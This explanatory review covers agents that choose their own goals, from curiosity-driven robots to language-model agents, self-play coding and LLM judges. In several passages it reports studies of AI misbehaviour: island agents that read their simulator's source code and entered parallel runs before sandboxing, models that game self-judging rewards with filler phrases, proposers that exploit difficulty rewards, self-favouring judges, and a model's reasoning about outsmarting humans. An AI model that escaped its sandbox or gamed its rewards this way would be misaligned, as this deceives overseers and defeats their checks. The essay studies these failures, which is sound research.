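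### Where goal spaces come from

All these methods choose goals from a goal space, and in most of them designers defined that space. The designers decide, for example, that a goal is a position for a cube or a path for a joystick. This makes success easy to check, but the agent can't pursue goals outside that space.

An agent can also learn its goal space from experience. Some robots learn from their camera images to compress each one into a short list of numbers. They then choose a list as a goal and try to make the camera's view match it. Designers don't have to name objects, but two images can be close in this space and still differ in ways that matter. For example, a diver may occupy only a few pixels of the survey robot's view, while a change in the light alters every pixel.

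Colas and colleagues note that agents with learned goal spaces usually sample goals within the range of what they have already encountered, which severely limits discovery. An agent can widen that range by observing another agent. *Unsupervised Learning of Goal Spaces for Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration* (2018) uses such observations to help a robot learn which outcomes it could aim for, so the robot's goals partly reflect what the other agent happened to do.

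Language can let an agent form goals beyond its experience. IMAGINE, an algorithm that Colas and colleagues describe in their survey, finds patterns in the goals it knows and recombines them. From "push the red ball" and "lift the blue cube", such an agent could form "push the blue cube". It learns to judge success from descriptions of its earlier attempts. Recombination can also produce a great many impossible goals, as Little-Zoo illustrates, so agents that compose goals in language have a greater need for a good way to choose between them. Teodorescu and Yuan (2022), in *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents*, regard the representation of goals as critically important because it shapes the route from easy goals to harder ones. More recent systems prompt a language model to propose the tasks directly.

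### How much the agent decides for itself

"Autotelic" suggests more independence than most of these agents have. Colas and colleagues apply the word to any agent that selects its own goals, including one whose designers supplied the goal space and the success tests. They even count Agent57, a program that plays Atari games, because it chooses how to balance the game's rewards against rewards for exploring.

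Their survey classifies 27 methods. In 12 of them, the designers define both the representation of goals and the success test. In another nine, the agent learns the representation but relies on the designers' test. The agent learns both in only six, and some of those use a narrow definition of success. For example, one method rewards an agent for developing skills that lead to easily distinguishable states, whether or not the differences matter to anyone.

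The designers also fix what makes a goal worth pursuing, so an agent guided by learning progress cannot decide to value some other quality. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) observes that in this line of research "an engineered signal or generator still defines developmental progress". The same is true of many newer systems built on language models. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a customer-service agent that trains on simulated users, who become harder to serve as it improves. The selection of users changes within a fixed space of tasks.

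Still, these agents discover some things that their designers did not specify. In the experiments with sticks and joysticks, the tools had the same status as every other object, and the agents learned for themselves that one object could move another. CURIOUS and MAGELLAN chose from goals they were given, which is the second degree of self-motivation. IMAGINE could formulate new goals, which is the third degree, but like the other agents it could not change its motive.

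### Goals that teach the agent something but do no good

Learning progress measures how fast an agent is improving at a goal, whether or not anyone wants that goal achieved. The Minecraft scene contained a shovel that had no use. Learning progress was the better method of choosing goals, but it led agents to practise more with this shovel. They moved it to a median of 34% of the possible positions, compared with 27% for agents that chose objects at random.

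It can be hard to tell which goals are useless, though. On the real robot, the left joystick controlled nothing, but an agent that practised with it had a 3.3% chance of touching the right joystick, which controlled a toy robot. A designer who removed the left joystick from the goal space would have made the toy harder to discover.

An agent may also neglect skills that people need. If the survey robot's emergency ascent succeeds 60% of the time and isn't improving, its learning progress is zero, just as it would be at 100%. Some agents multiply learning progress by one minus the success rate, to favour goals they are bad at, but when progress is zero the product is still zero. The research team would want the robot to keep trying new approaches to the ascent, or at least to report the problem before launch.

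Practice can also do damage. Suppose the robot sets itself the goal of passing within ten centimetres of a coral wall, and its success rate rises from 0.30 to 0.50. If its other goals are holding position and docking, as in the earlier example, it will spend 83% of its time on close passes, and at least half of them will fail. In the simulated experiments, the program put the arm, sticks and toys back in place after every attempt, so failures did no lasting damage, but broken coral would not be restored before the robot's next attempt.

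Using the absolute value of progress might cause a further problem in a more capable agent. CURIOUS used progress to choose which types of goal to attempt, and which to train on when it learned from stored attempts, but it did not plan ahead to increase its absolute progress. An agent that did could increase its total by letting a skill decay and then relearning it. A fall from 0.95 to 0.50 and a return to 0.95 would count as 0.90 of absolute progress, even though the agent would be no better than before.

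Removing dangerous goals from the goal space does not prevent all damage, because a robot can break coral while pursuing a goal unrelated to coral, such as following a rock wall. Designers can also penalize damage, but penalties are as hard to specify completely as any other reward function, and they require the robot to detect the damage.

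## Language models that invent their own tasks

A language model can supply a rough sense of what people consider worth doing, which learning progress lacks. For example, an agent guided by learning progress would neglect the survey robot's unreliable emergency ascent once the ascent stopped improving. A language model given a summary of the robot's skills would probably suggest fixing the ascent first, because people have written a lot about why emergency procedures have to work.

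### How a model generates goals

A system of this kind repeatedly asks a language model for the next goal. In simplified notation,

*g* ~ *M*(*i*, *s*, *K*, *H*)

where *M* is the language model, *i* is a standing instruction from the designers, *s* is a description of the current state, *K* is a list of the agent's skills and *H* is a record of its past attempts. The symbol ~ means that the answer can vary from one request to the next.

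For the survey robot, *i* might be a request for a useful task slightly harder than the last one. The state might be "12 metres deep, beside a rock wall, battery at 80%". *K* might list holding position and following a wall, and *H* might record three failures to dock in a strong current. The model could then return the goal "dock behind the wall, where the current is weaker". Another part of the system turns the goal into actions, and something has to judge whether the robot succeeded. The program adds the result to *H* and any new skill to *K*, and includes both in the next request.

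In most of these systems, the model does not change during the run. The agent stores what it learns in *K* and *H*, which people can read. The agent's preferences among tasks come from the instruction and the model. Because the model learned from text that people wrote and from their judgments of its answers, it tends to suggest the kind of task that people have called interesting.

### Voyager and OMNI-EPIC

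Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built Voyager, an early agent of this kind, for the game Minecraft. Its standing instruction included the sentence "My ultimate goal is to discover as many diverse things as possible." OpenAI's model GPT-4 received this instruction along with the agent's inventory, health, hunger and surroundings, and the tasks it had completed or failed. GPT-4 then chose the next task and wrote a program to carry it out, with up to four rounds of corrections. In a separate request, GPT-4 judged whether the program had achieved the task. If it had, the agent saved the program in a library of skills that later programs could reuse.

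Within 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other agents in the comparison. When the researchers replaced GPT-4's choice of tasks with a random one, the number of items fell by 93%, because many tasks are too hard if an agent attempts them out of order. A hand-written sequence of tasks also did worse than GPT-4's choices, although in Forestier and colleagues' Minecraft scene such a sequence had beaten self-chosen goals. Voyager's world was much larger, and a fixed sequence could not be adjusted to the agent's location.

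GPT-4 also had the advantage that Minecraft is very well documented. It still sometimes proposed impossible tasks, such as making a copper sword, which does not exist in the game. It also occasionally misjudged success, failing to recognize spider string as evidence that the agent had beaten a spider.

In *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024), the language model invents the world as well as the task. The system picks a task from its archive, retrieves similar ones, including failures, and prompts the model for a new task that is interesting and learnable. The model then writes code for a simulated world, a reward and a success test. Next, the model compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive, and the system discards it if it adds nothing interesting. A simulated robot trains on the remaining tasks. After one robot failed to cross some rough terrain, the system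 proposed an easier course with fewer obstacles.

Faldor and colleagues used a model to judge which tasks were interesting because earlier mathematical definitions of interestingness had failed when programs optimised them. Learnability alone is also not enough, since a robot could practise kicking a ball into slightly different parts of a goal forever. Their full system produced significantly more varied tasks than a version without the interestingness criterion. However, 50 people who checked whether robots had completed their tasks agreed with the system only 72.7% of the time. Developers have since trained language models on problems that the models propose and a program checks.

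### Agents without an assigned task

In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) added a task-proposing step to an ordinary problem-solving agent. If the user did not supply a task, the agent had to propose one before doing anything else. It could read and write files, including a memory file that persisted between runs. Its instructions encouraged it to be curious and explore its surroundings, which Nachkov and colleagues call "programmed curiosity".

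The agent solved its own tasks well but chose unadventurous ones. It wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap year checker, a palindrome checker and several programs for identifying square numbers. Nachkov and colleagues note that such exercises are common in the text used to train language models. The agent also repeated itself, sometimes because it had recorded a result without recording the task. Users could steer it towards more novel tasks, but it did not save their advice, so the effect soon wore off. It explored its files only when the instructions encouraged it to, and then often read the same ones repeatedly.

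This agent ran on Qwen3-4B, a small model of about four billion parameters, so its lack of imagination is weak evidence about larger models. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) tested six leading models of the time without a task-proposing step. Each agent's prompt included the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want." The agent could save notes and send messages to a human operator. It worked in ten cycles, and its closing note from each cycle began the next.

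Szeider ran each model three times and sorted the 18 runs into three patterns:

- **Projects (seven runs).** One agent designed an algorithm inspired by the trails that ants leave, wrote a program for it and looked for bugs.
- **Experiments on itself (four runs).** One agent predicted that it would start its next cycle by messaging the operator. It began by rereading its notes instead, and treated the failed prediction as a discovery.
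- **Philosophy (seven runs).** One agent compared its identity to a jazz improvisation and went on to theories of consciousness.

All six runs of the two OpenAI models produced projects, and all three runs of Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy. If every run had been equally likely to follow any of the patterns, at least three of the six models would each have kept to a single pattern only about 2% of the time. The models therefore probably differ, although the evidence is weaker because Szeider derived the categories from the same 18 runs. He considers training on human text the most plausible explanation for the behaviour.

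The set-up also narrowed the agents' options. Their prompt described them as "designed for continuous exploration". They had access only to notes and an operator, so they could do little except think and write.

### Thirteen agents on an island

*Is this machine playing?*, by Nathan Cloos, Antonio Norelli and colleagues at MIT, describes 13 agents, all called Eko, that each had a body and a separate copy of a simulated island to explore for 30 hours. Every agent ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 inside Claude Code, the company's coding assistant. The researchers gave the agents no objective or score.

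The island had platforms of various heights, the tallest a 20-metre column called the Spire. It also had 12 cubes, a rock and a ring. An agent received a text description of every object and could move, jump, stop, pick something up, place it or throw it. If the rock landed hard enough, new cubes appeared, but the researchers did not tell the agents this.

Each session opened with the word "Begin". Whenever the model ended its turn, it received the automatic message "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." Every hour, the program cleared the conversation and reset the island to its original state. The researchers added these resets because agents that ran for several hours without one became less active and often fell into idle loops.

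Only an agent's files survived a reset. One file recorded events, and the agent could add to it but was told not to change earlier entries. Another contained techniques and beliefs, which the agent was supposed to revise when it learned better. A new session started with all of the second file and a one-line summary of each event in the first. Five minutes before every reset, a message reminded the agent to update its files.

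In early trials, the researchers did not isolate the agents properly. Some read the source code of their world or entered parallel runs, and some worked out that they were in an experiment. The researchers then put each agent in a sandbox, and they recommend similar containment for other agents that play.

### What the agents did

The agents started in the same place with the same files, but they soon began doing different things. Agent 9 reached the top of the Spire in its second hour by using the rock and some cubes as steps. Two hours later, it spelled its name in cubes. In its fifth hour, it threw the ring into the sea and built a heart of cubes as a memorial. Later it used the ring as a basketball hoop and bowled the rock at ten cubes. It spent the second half of its run laying out patterns, including a sundial and the constellation Orion.

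Agent 12 drew a figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions, checking its notes each time for something it had not yet drawn. Agent 1 surrounded a monument with eight cubes and challenged itself to hop all the way round without touching the ground. *Researchers Stranded an AI Agent on a Virtual Island* (Wright, 2026) describes how Agent 2 lost the ring, the rock and a cube to the sea. It arranged four cubes as a memorial, walked to each in turn and stood in the middle for the rest of the session. A few hours later it built a temple with an obelisk and an altar. Some agents also rested, answering the automatic message with a single full stop.

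The researchers identify four signs of play in this behaviour, drawn from earlier research on people and animals. The agents made up their own rules, returned to activities in new forms, engaged in make-believe and seemed to pursue their goals for their own sake.

Agent 10 provided an example of the last of these in its 22nd hour, when it wrote a program to juggle two cubes, though nobody had asked it to. The program reported 50 successful cycles in 2.4 seconds. The agent noticed that this was impossible, since a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to go up and come down. Its program had been grabbing each cube again almost as soon as it let go. The agent withdrew the false record, although it would have lost nothing by keeping it. It then added a delay and completed ten real cycles in 30.7 seconds.

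### Tests after 30 hours

The researchers then assigned the 13 agents four goals, with an hour for each, and compared them with 13 identical agents that had never been on the island.

| Goal | With 30 hours' experience | Without experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-cube towers as possible | 62% built more than two | 15% built more than two |
| Put objects on top of the Spire | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
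| Throw a cube onto the Spire without climbing | Three of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | No overall gain | Similar heights |

The 12 original cubes were enough for only two towers, so an agent had to make more cubes by throwing the rock. Eight of the experienced agents built more than two towers, compared with two of the inexperienced agents. If experience made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 4% of the time. The best experienced agent built 16 towers, and the best inexperienced one built six.

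Inexperienced agents could still learn during the test. One built two towers, declared the goal complete and went exploring. It noticed a cube that had not been there before, suspected that the rock had produced it, and made enough new cubes for three more towers. The hour may also have been enough for agents to learn everything they needed for the tallest tower, which would explain why experience did not help.

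These tests show that time on the island was useful, but they do not isolate the effect of choosing one's own goals. To measure that effect, the researchers would have needed a third group that spent 30 hours on assigned practice. That group might have learned to build towers faster, but designers would have had to know which skills to assign.

### Editing the agents' memories

The model's parameters never changed, so any improvement had to come from the files. To confirm this, the researchers deleted every mention of one technique or belief from an agent's files and compared the edited agent with the original. Each version attempted each goal five times.

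The researchers first removed the rock technique from Agent 2's files. The average number of towers it built fell from six to two, the most that the original cubes allow, and its scores on the other goals did not change significantly. The agent's knowledge of the technique was therefore in those files.

Some notes made the agents perform worse. Agent 7 had wrongly recorded that placing cubes was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. When the researchers deleted this note, the agent built significantly taller towers. In the original test of tower height, two experienced agents stacked only four cubes, fewer than any agent without experience.

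Agent 12 made a more serious mistake. It recorded as "verified" that jumping barely lifted it off the ground, and concluded that climbing was "a dead end". Other agents climbed by jumping, but Agent 12 never got onto a raised platform in its 30 hours or in the later tests. The note discouraged attempts that would have disproved it, and may help explain why the agent spent so much of its time drawing on the ground.

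Random choices help an agent like CURIOUS avoid this trap, but a written warning can rule out a goal indefinitely. The files included an instruction to correct disproved beliefs immediately, but agents rarely deleted anything. The researchers suggest letting several agents share their findings, since different agents tended to make different mistakes.

### A throw the designers did not know about

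The researchers designed the rock to see whether agents would discover what it did. Six of the agents found that they could throw an object while jumping, a technique the researchers had not planned for.

Agent 1's records show how it worked this out. A cube it threw straight up from the ground reached 19.55 metres, just short of the Spire. When it threw one while rising in a jump, it expected a height of about 26 metres and measured 32.24. It suspected that the cube had picked up some of the agent's upward speed. If so, a cube thrown on the way down should not go as high as one thrown from the ground, despite being released higher up. It tried this, and the cube reached only 16.27 metres.

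The simulator's code confirms the explanation. Leaving out a limit on speed, the velocity of a thrown object is

*v* = *s* × *d* + 6*u* + 0.35*b*

where *s* is the speed the agent chooses, *d* is the direction, *u* is one metre per second upwards and *b* is the velocity of the agent's body. Jumping makes the last term point upwards, and falling makes it point downwards. OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex, had added this term when it wrote the simulator. The researchers had not asked for it and did not know it was there.

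Deleting the technique from Agent 1's files increased the time it needed to throw a cube onto the Spire from 60 seconds to 19 minutes, but improved its score for putting objects there. The researchers think that without the impressive throw, the agent went back to carrying objects up and placing them, which was slower but more reliable.

The technique relies on the fact that an object thrown from a moving body carries some of that body's motion. This is true in the real world, and Claude would have encountered it in its training. The agents discovered that it was also true on the island, and they tested it carefully. They were less careful at other times. For example, one agent concluded that the ring flew further because of its aerodynamic shape, but the simulator has no aerodynamics.

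### How much the instructions explain

A file called SOUL.md described each agent as naturally curious, easily bored and fond of exploring and learning. One could therefore object that the agents were simply following instructions.

The researchers ran five more agents for 30 hours without the file and with a much shorter prompt, and the study's appendix reports no clear difference in the range of activities. The description of a curious character therefore does not seem to have been necessary.

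The agents still had other encouragement, however. They received an automatic message to keep going, and their note template included instructions to mark beliefs as verified or hypothetical and to record what would confirm or refute a hypothesis. An agent that reads these instructions at the start of every session has a good reason to run experiments. The comparison was also small and relied on counting kinds of activity from a fixed list, so it may not have shown changes in how long or how inventively the agents pursued them.

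The file was not sufficient either. Five agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five on Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had the same file but engaged in a much narrower range of activities. Only one GPT-5.5 agent reported building a tower, and no Kimi agent reported making patterns on the ground. The model seems to matter more than the description of its character, although each model also ran in a different coding assistant, which could account for some of the difference.

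### Whether the agents were playing

The evidence that the behaviour counts as play relies heavily on language models. Claude Opus 5 rated episodes from 0 to 100 on each of the four signs, using examples of human play as a guide. Opus 4.7 agents had about five times the total score of agents running on Haiku 4.5, a smaller Claude model. But the total adds up the scores of all episodes, so an agent could score highly by doing many things or by doing a few very playfully. Opus 4.7, the model the agents themselves ran on, also sorted their activities into types.

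The rating model was instructed to count only episodes with a visible effect in the world, so agents could not earn points for talk alone. It could still use their commentary to interpret their actions. The commentary matters most for make-believe, because four cubes in a diamond are recognizable as a memorial only if the agent has called them one.

A more basic doubt concerns where the activities came from. Slashdot's *Left Alone With Nothing To Do, AI Agents Started Playing* (2026) reports that Eunice Yiu, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks the agents may have been genuinely playing, but that their behaviour alone cannot rule out that they were obeying the prompt or imitating people. Basketball, bowling, Orion, temples and Christmas trees all come from human culture. Phillip Isola, one of the MIT researchers, accepts much of this, calling the system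 "an artifact that learned from our culture" and rejecting the idea that it magically decided to play.

The study argues that the agents cannot have been just replaying examples from their training, because they learned facts about an unfamiliar world and later used them. This is a good argument about their skills but a weaker one about their goals, since an agent could borrow the idea of bowling from people and still have to discover how a rock rolls on this island. However, borrowing does not make the behaviour less self-directed, any more than it does for children, who also learn most of their games from others.

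### The degree of self-motivation

All of these systems formulate goals that their designers did not list, under instructions that stay the same throughout a run.

| System | Standing instruction | Does a separate step ask for a task? |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Discover as many different things as possible | Yes |
| Faldor and colleagues | Propose new tasks that are interesting and learnable | Yes |
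| Nachkov and colleagues | Be curious and explore the files | Yes |
| Szeider | Do what you want and choose what to explore | No |
| *Is this machine playing?* | Be curious and keep doing whatever you want | No |

This is the third degree of self-motivation, in which an agent invents goals under a fixed motive. It could also be classed as the first degree, with bowling as a subgoal of obeying the message that asks the agent to continue. But almost any activity would satisfy that message, so the goal of obeying it does not explain why one agent bowled and another drew butterflies.

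The island agents did not clearly reach the fourth degree, at which the motive itself changes. Their interests shifted as their notes accumulated, but new beliefs about what was possible could have caused this. Agent 12, for example, might have loved climbing if it had known it could climb. To detect a change of motive, researchers would need to correct an agent's false beliefs and see whether its earlier preferences returned.

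The agents stayed with some activities for a long time. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* lists, as a weakness of current systems, that they cannot maintain and pursue goals independently over extended interactions. Agent 12's 25 sessions of drawing are a partial counterexample, although it depended on a program that restarted it every hour and gave it its notes.

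Using a language model makes the motive harder to inspect. Designers can read the formula for learning progress or a standing instruction, but the model's own preferences are spread across billions of parameters. Szeider suggests that observing agents without a task could help developers predict what the agents will do when idle or given unclear instructions. A research team could test the survey robot's model this way before a mission. The test would need to resemble the mission closely, because an agent's choices depend on what it has available. Claude Opus 4.1 turned to philosophy when it had only notes and an operator, while a later version of the same model used a rock and some cubes for bowling.

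## Agents that write their own measures of success

Designers who define a goal space usually supply a test of success for each goal, but an agent that invents its own goal also needs a new test. Suppose a language model proposes that the survey robot find the healthiest part of a reef. The robot might measure health by counting the fish in its camera images, but it could then pass the test by hovering near one circling shoal and counting the same fish repeatedly.

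The specification problem therefore applies to the test as well. The fish count is a proxy for the health of the reef, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes applies to it. An agent can also get the test wrong by accident, as one of the island agents did when it first counted its juggling cycles. A faulty test does more damage if the agent trains on the test's results, because each false success makes the same mistake more likely.

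### Checking answers by running a program

Tests are safest when they come from something outside the model. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained language models to propose and solve their own coding problems, using a program that runs Python code to check each model's work. Each problem starts from a program *p*, an input *i* and the output *o* = *p*(*i*). When solving it, the model sees part of this and has to work out the rest.

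| Type of problem | What the solver sees | What it must find | How the checker marks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Program and input | The output | Compares it with the real output |
| Abduction | Program and output | A suitable input | Runs the program on that input |
| Induction | Some inputs and outputs, with a description | The program | Runs it on inputs the solver has not seen |

Training repeats five steps:

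1. **Propose.** The model looks at a few of its earlier problems and writes one that differs from them.
2. **Validate.** The checker runs the program. It rejects any program that crashes, uses a forbidden software package or gives different outputs when run twice.
3. **Solve.** The model attempts the valid problems.
4. **Verify.** The checker runs code again to mark the answers.
5. **Update.** The training algorithm adjusts the model according to its rewards in both roles.

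Zhao and colleagues supplied only one example to start the process, a program that returns its input unchanged.

The solver earns 1 point for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on *r*, the solver's average success rate on the problem:

reward = 0 if *r* = 0 or *r* = 1, and 1 − *r* otherwise

If the solver succeeds on two of eight attempts at a problem, *r* is 0.25 and the proposer's reward is 0.75. The reward would be 0.5 for four successes and zero for none or eight. It is highest, at 0.875, when the solver succeeds only once, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. The reward also depends on luck. If the solver has a 2% chance of success on each attempt, it will fail all eight about 85% of the time, and the proposer will get no reward for a hard but solvable problem.

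The method raised the average score of a seven-billion-parameter model, already specialised in code, from 40.2 to 50.4 out of 100 on coding and mathematics benchmarks. The best comparable model trained on human-selected problems scored 48.6 after 57,000 examples. Most of the improvement was in mathematics, where the score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although the model had practised only on code. Llama 3.1-8B, an older model from Meta, improved less, from 16.0 to 19.2, and reached 20.5 when trained on human-selected problems instead.

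Zhao and colleagues also trained only the solver role of a general-purpose model, so that the model still proposed problems but did not learn to propose better ones. Its average score rose from 39.8 to 45.4, compared with 46.8 when they trained both roles. About 80% of the improvement therefore did not depend on learning to choose goals, and reliable marking seems to have mattered more.

### What an outside checker misses

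The checker scores answers but not the reasoning behind them. During training, the Llama model occasionally produced reasoning that alarmed the researchers. One response included the aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and conclude that such systems still need oversight. A strange sentence from a small model is weak evidence of a hidden aim, but a test that scores only answers would not reveal such an aim if the model had one.

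Passing a checker also doesn't show that a problem is worth solving. Some systems reward the proposer for medium difficulty with the formula 1 − 2|*r* − 0.5|, where *r* is the solver's success rate. *Skill Self-Play* (2026) warns that a proposer can exploit this by writing ill-posed or unsolvable problems. For example, a question so vague that the solver matches the expected answer half the time would earn the maximum reward. The proposed remedy is a filter that gives no reward for badly formed problems. Even so, *Tool-R0* (2026) reports that small models sometimes wrote tasks that passed automatic checks but were poor training material.

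*CompassPlay* (2026) addresses the question of value more directly by rewarding the proposer when training on a problem would change the solver in much the same direction as training on a set of reference problems. In its coding experiments, that set is fixed and comes from outside the system. The model still invents its own practice problems, but whoever selects the reference problems decides what the practice is meant to improve.

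Designers can also make the checker stricter. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) uses formal verification, which requires a proof that a program meets its specification, so passing a few tests is not enough. However, the proof does not show that the specification is good, and anything the specification omits remains unchecked.

All these methods need a subject where a program can check the answers. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) points out that without such checks, the proposer can't reliably tell how difficult its tasks are and tends to favour familiar ones. No program can check, for example, whether the survey robot has found the healthiest part of a reef.

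### Letting a model judge

A language model can give an opinion on almost anything, including the health of a reef, so it is an obvious substitute for an outside checker. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) tested what happens when a model learns from its own verdicts. A small model answered school mathematics problems and was then asked, "Is the answer correct?" Its reward rose with the probability it assigned to "Yes".

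At first this worked almost as well as training on the true answers, and accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. When the researchers continued training for much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write solutions that it would rate highly, by repeating the final answer many times or including empty phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

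Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the verdicts of four different models, reasoning that a trick that worked on one might not work on the others. Accuracy still collapsed, because the model being judged found phrases that most of the judges accepted. Showing the judge the true answer to 10% of the problems kept accuracy stable, and even 1% largely prevented the collapse.

Another way to train a model without true answers is to have it attempt a problem several times and treat its most common answer as correct. This rewards agreement, which a model can achieve without being right. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that was asked about preparing a sugar solution. Its working reached the correct amount, 68.4 grams, but it gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel. All its attempts at each question agreed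 on 0, so it received a perfect reward both times.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes a similar collapse, and *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which compares many such experiments, suggests that it is common. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 training steps while the reward kept rising. The comparison also gives a reason to be cautious about the 1% result, because in another experiment, true answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse only when the researchers chose those problems carefully. A few true answers can evidently help a lot, but how many an agent needs probably depends on the task.

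Judges can fail without any training against them. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured whether models are too lenient towards their own work. They used criteria that a program could check, so that they knew when a judge was wrong, and calculated

ratio = share of its own failures that a judge passes / share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

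A ratio of 1 means the judge treats its own work the same as other models' work. On tests of computer code, the ratio was about 20 for OpenAI's GPT-5, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.97 for a small Google model. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, but it made a disproportionate share of its mistakes when judging its own work. If it wrongly passed one in 1,000 of other models' failures, for instance, it would wrongly pass about 20 in 1,000 of its own.

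The bias was much weaker for simple instructions such as avoiding commas, where only two of the 12 models showed a statistically significant effect. A panel of five judges from different model families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

Some apparent favouritism may arise because a model misunderstands a problem, which leads it to write a wrong answer and later approve it. To allow for this, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compares judges' verdicts on their own work with their verdicts on another model's work. Only 51% of the examples from earlier studies remained statistically significant, although these accounted for most of the measured bias. Pombal and colleagues report a bias that remained after they accounted for difficulty and the quality of the judge. The cause makes little difference for an agent that tests itself, since it will accept a failed attempt either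 way.

### Revising the objective during the work

An agent could improve its test of success as it learns, instead of looking for one test that never fails. Du, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents*, built a system called SAGA that does this for scientific design. They observe that optimisers exploit errors in fixed objectives. A program that searches for molecules with a high predicted effect will find some that are effective and others whose effect the predictor overestimates. Scientists normally notice the bad ones, adjust the objective and run the search again. SAGA automates this cycle with two nested loops.

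The inner loop is an ordinary optimiser. It generates candidates, scores them against the current objectives, keeps the best and repeats. The outer loop has three further parts, all based on language models:

- A *planner* reads the overall goal and the latest report, then proposes objectives and how much weight to give each one.
- An *implementer* turns each objective into a program that calculates a score. It looks for suitable methods online, writes the code and tests it. If it can't find a reliable way to calculate an objective, the planner has to propose something else.
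- An *analyser* examines the candidates from the inner loop, reports what is wrong with them and decides whether to continue.

In one task, SAGA designed antibiotics against the bacterium *E. coli*, starting with objectives for antibacterial activity, low toxicity, novelty and ease of manufacture. When the researchers ran the inner loop alone, it over-optimised predicted activity and produced molecules that did not look much like usable drugs. In the full system, the analyser found a trade-off between activity and resemblance to known drugs, and found that many of the top molecules contained chemical groups that the body breaks down quickly. The planner added a score for stability in the body and a filter for drug-like molecules, and the next candidates were better on both counts.

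The researchers had 28 of SAGA's molecules made and tested them in a laboratory. Four stopped more than 80% of bacterial growth at 128 micrograms per millilitre when combined with a substance that makes the bacterium's outer membrane easier to penetrate. The most potent of the four worked at 16 micrograms per millilitre, but only compound 8, which required 128, showed minimal toxicity to both types of human cell at its effective dose. An objective based on potency alone would therefore have favoured a more toxic molecule.

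Compound 8 is a starting point for research and needs to become more potent. The laboratory tests covered only molecules from SAGA, so the evidence that revising the objectives helped comes mainly from computer scores.

People still write the overall goal and any background information, which the planner and analyser receive in every round. Du and colleagues call these a "persistent scientific charter". People can also supply the first objectives, and they choose how closely to supervise the system. In *co-pilot* mode, scientists review the new objectives and the analysis. In *semi-pilot* mode they comment only on the analysis, and in *autopilot* mode they review neither. Since the final goal always comes from people, SAGA has only the first degree of self-motivation.

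### Many proxies and one fixed evaluation

SAGA's planner could replace a flawed objective with another flawed one. Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026), in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, try to reduce this risk by keeping many objectives at once. Their agents looked for better ways to solve 3-SAT problems, which involve setting variables to true or false so that they satisfy a long list of conditions. One agent wrote programs to score the solvers that other agents designed. The search produced 414 designs and 42 objectives, the first of which a person had written.

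Each objective ranks all the designs, and the system combines the rankings. Before scaling, the weight of objective *i* is

*wᵢ* = max(*τᵢ*, 0) × 0.9ᵃ

where *τᵢ* measures how well its ranking typically agrees with the others, from −1 to 1, and *a* is its age in rounds. A new objective with an agreement of 0.5 has a weight of 0.5. One with an agreement of 0.8 that is ten rounds old has a weight of about 0.28. An objective that mostly disagrees with the rest has no weight at all. Another agent can adjust these weights after reviewing the results.

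The agents could not change the final evaluation. To move on to larger problems, a solver had to solve more than half of 100 problems of a given size within a fixed number of steps. On new problems with 2,560 variables, the leading design needed a median of about 655,000 steps. The original method, with its settings tuned, solved fewer than half of them in 25 million steps, so the leading design was more than 38 times faster by this measure.

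The combined ranking also exposed a misleading result. The person-written objective, which predicted performance on large problems from performance on small ones, ranked design 247 second and the eventual leader sixth. Design 247 had been tested only on problems with up to 320 variables. The combined ranking put it in 172nd place.

But the search could succeed without revised objectives. The researchers repeated it with different ways of choosing the objective, starting each run from a solver that could handle 453 variables.

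| Objective | Largest problem size solved |
|---|---|
| Changing collection of objectives | 1,280 |
| The same, without the agent that reviews the weights | 905 |
| Fixed person-written objective, first run | 2,560 |
| Fixed person-written objective, second run | 640 |

The first run with a fixed objective found the fastest solver of all, but the second did badly. The runs are too few to show which approach is better on average. Agreement between objectives is a limited safeguard, because the same language model wrote nearly all of them and they may share its mistakes. One group of 23 similar objectives held 74% of the total weight. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a well-informed majority from an "echo chamber".

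### Revising a proxy and replacing the aim

An agent that rewrites its objectives can do two very different things. If *A* is the aim and *P* is the proxy the agent uses to measure it, the changes are

revising the proxy: (*A*, *P*) → (*A*, *P*′)

replacing the aim: (*A*, *P*) → (*A*′, *P*′)

In the first case, *A* is the standard for deciding whether *P*′ is an improvement. SAGA added a score for stability in the body because a drug that breaks down too quickly is of little use to a patient. In the second case, the agent's standard has changed too, so it may regard *P*′ as an improvement when the people who set the goal would not.

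The same change to an agent's measures of success can revise a proxy or give up part of the aim, depending on why the agent makes it. Suppose SAGA, whose aim was to find a safe antibiotic, deleted its toxicity score. It would be revising a proxy if it had found a more accurate way to predict toxicity, but giving up on safety if it deleted the score because too few molecules passed.

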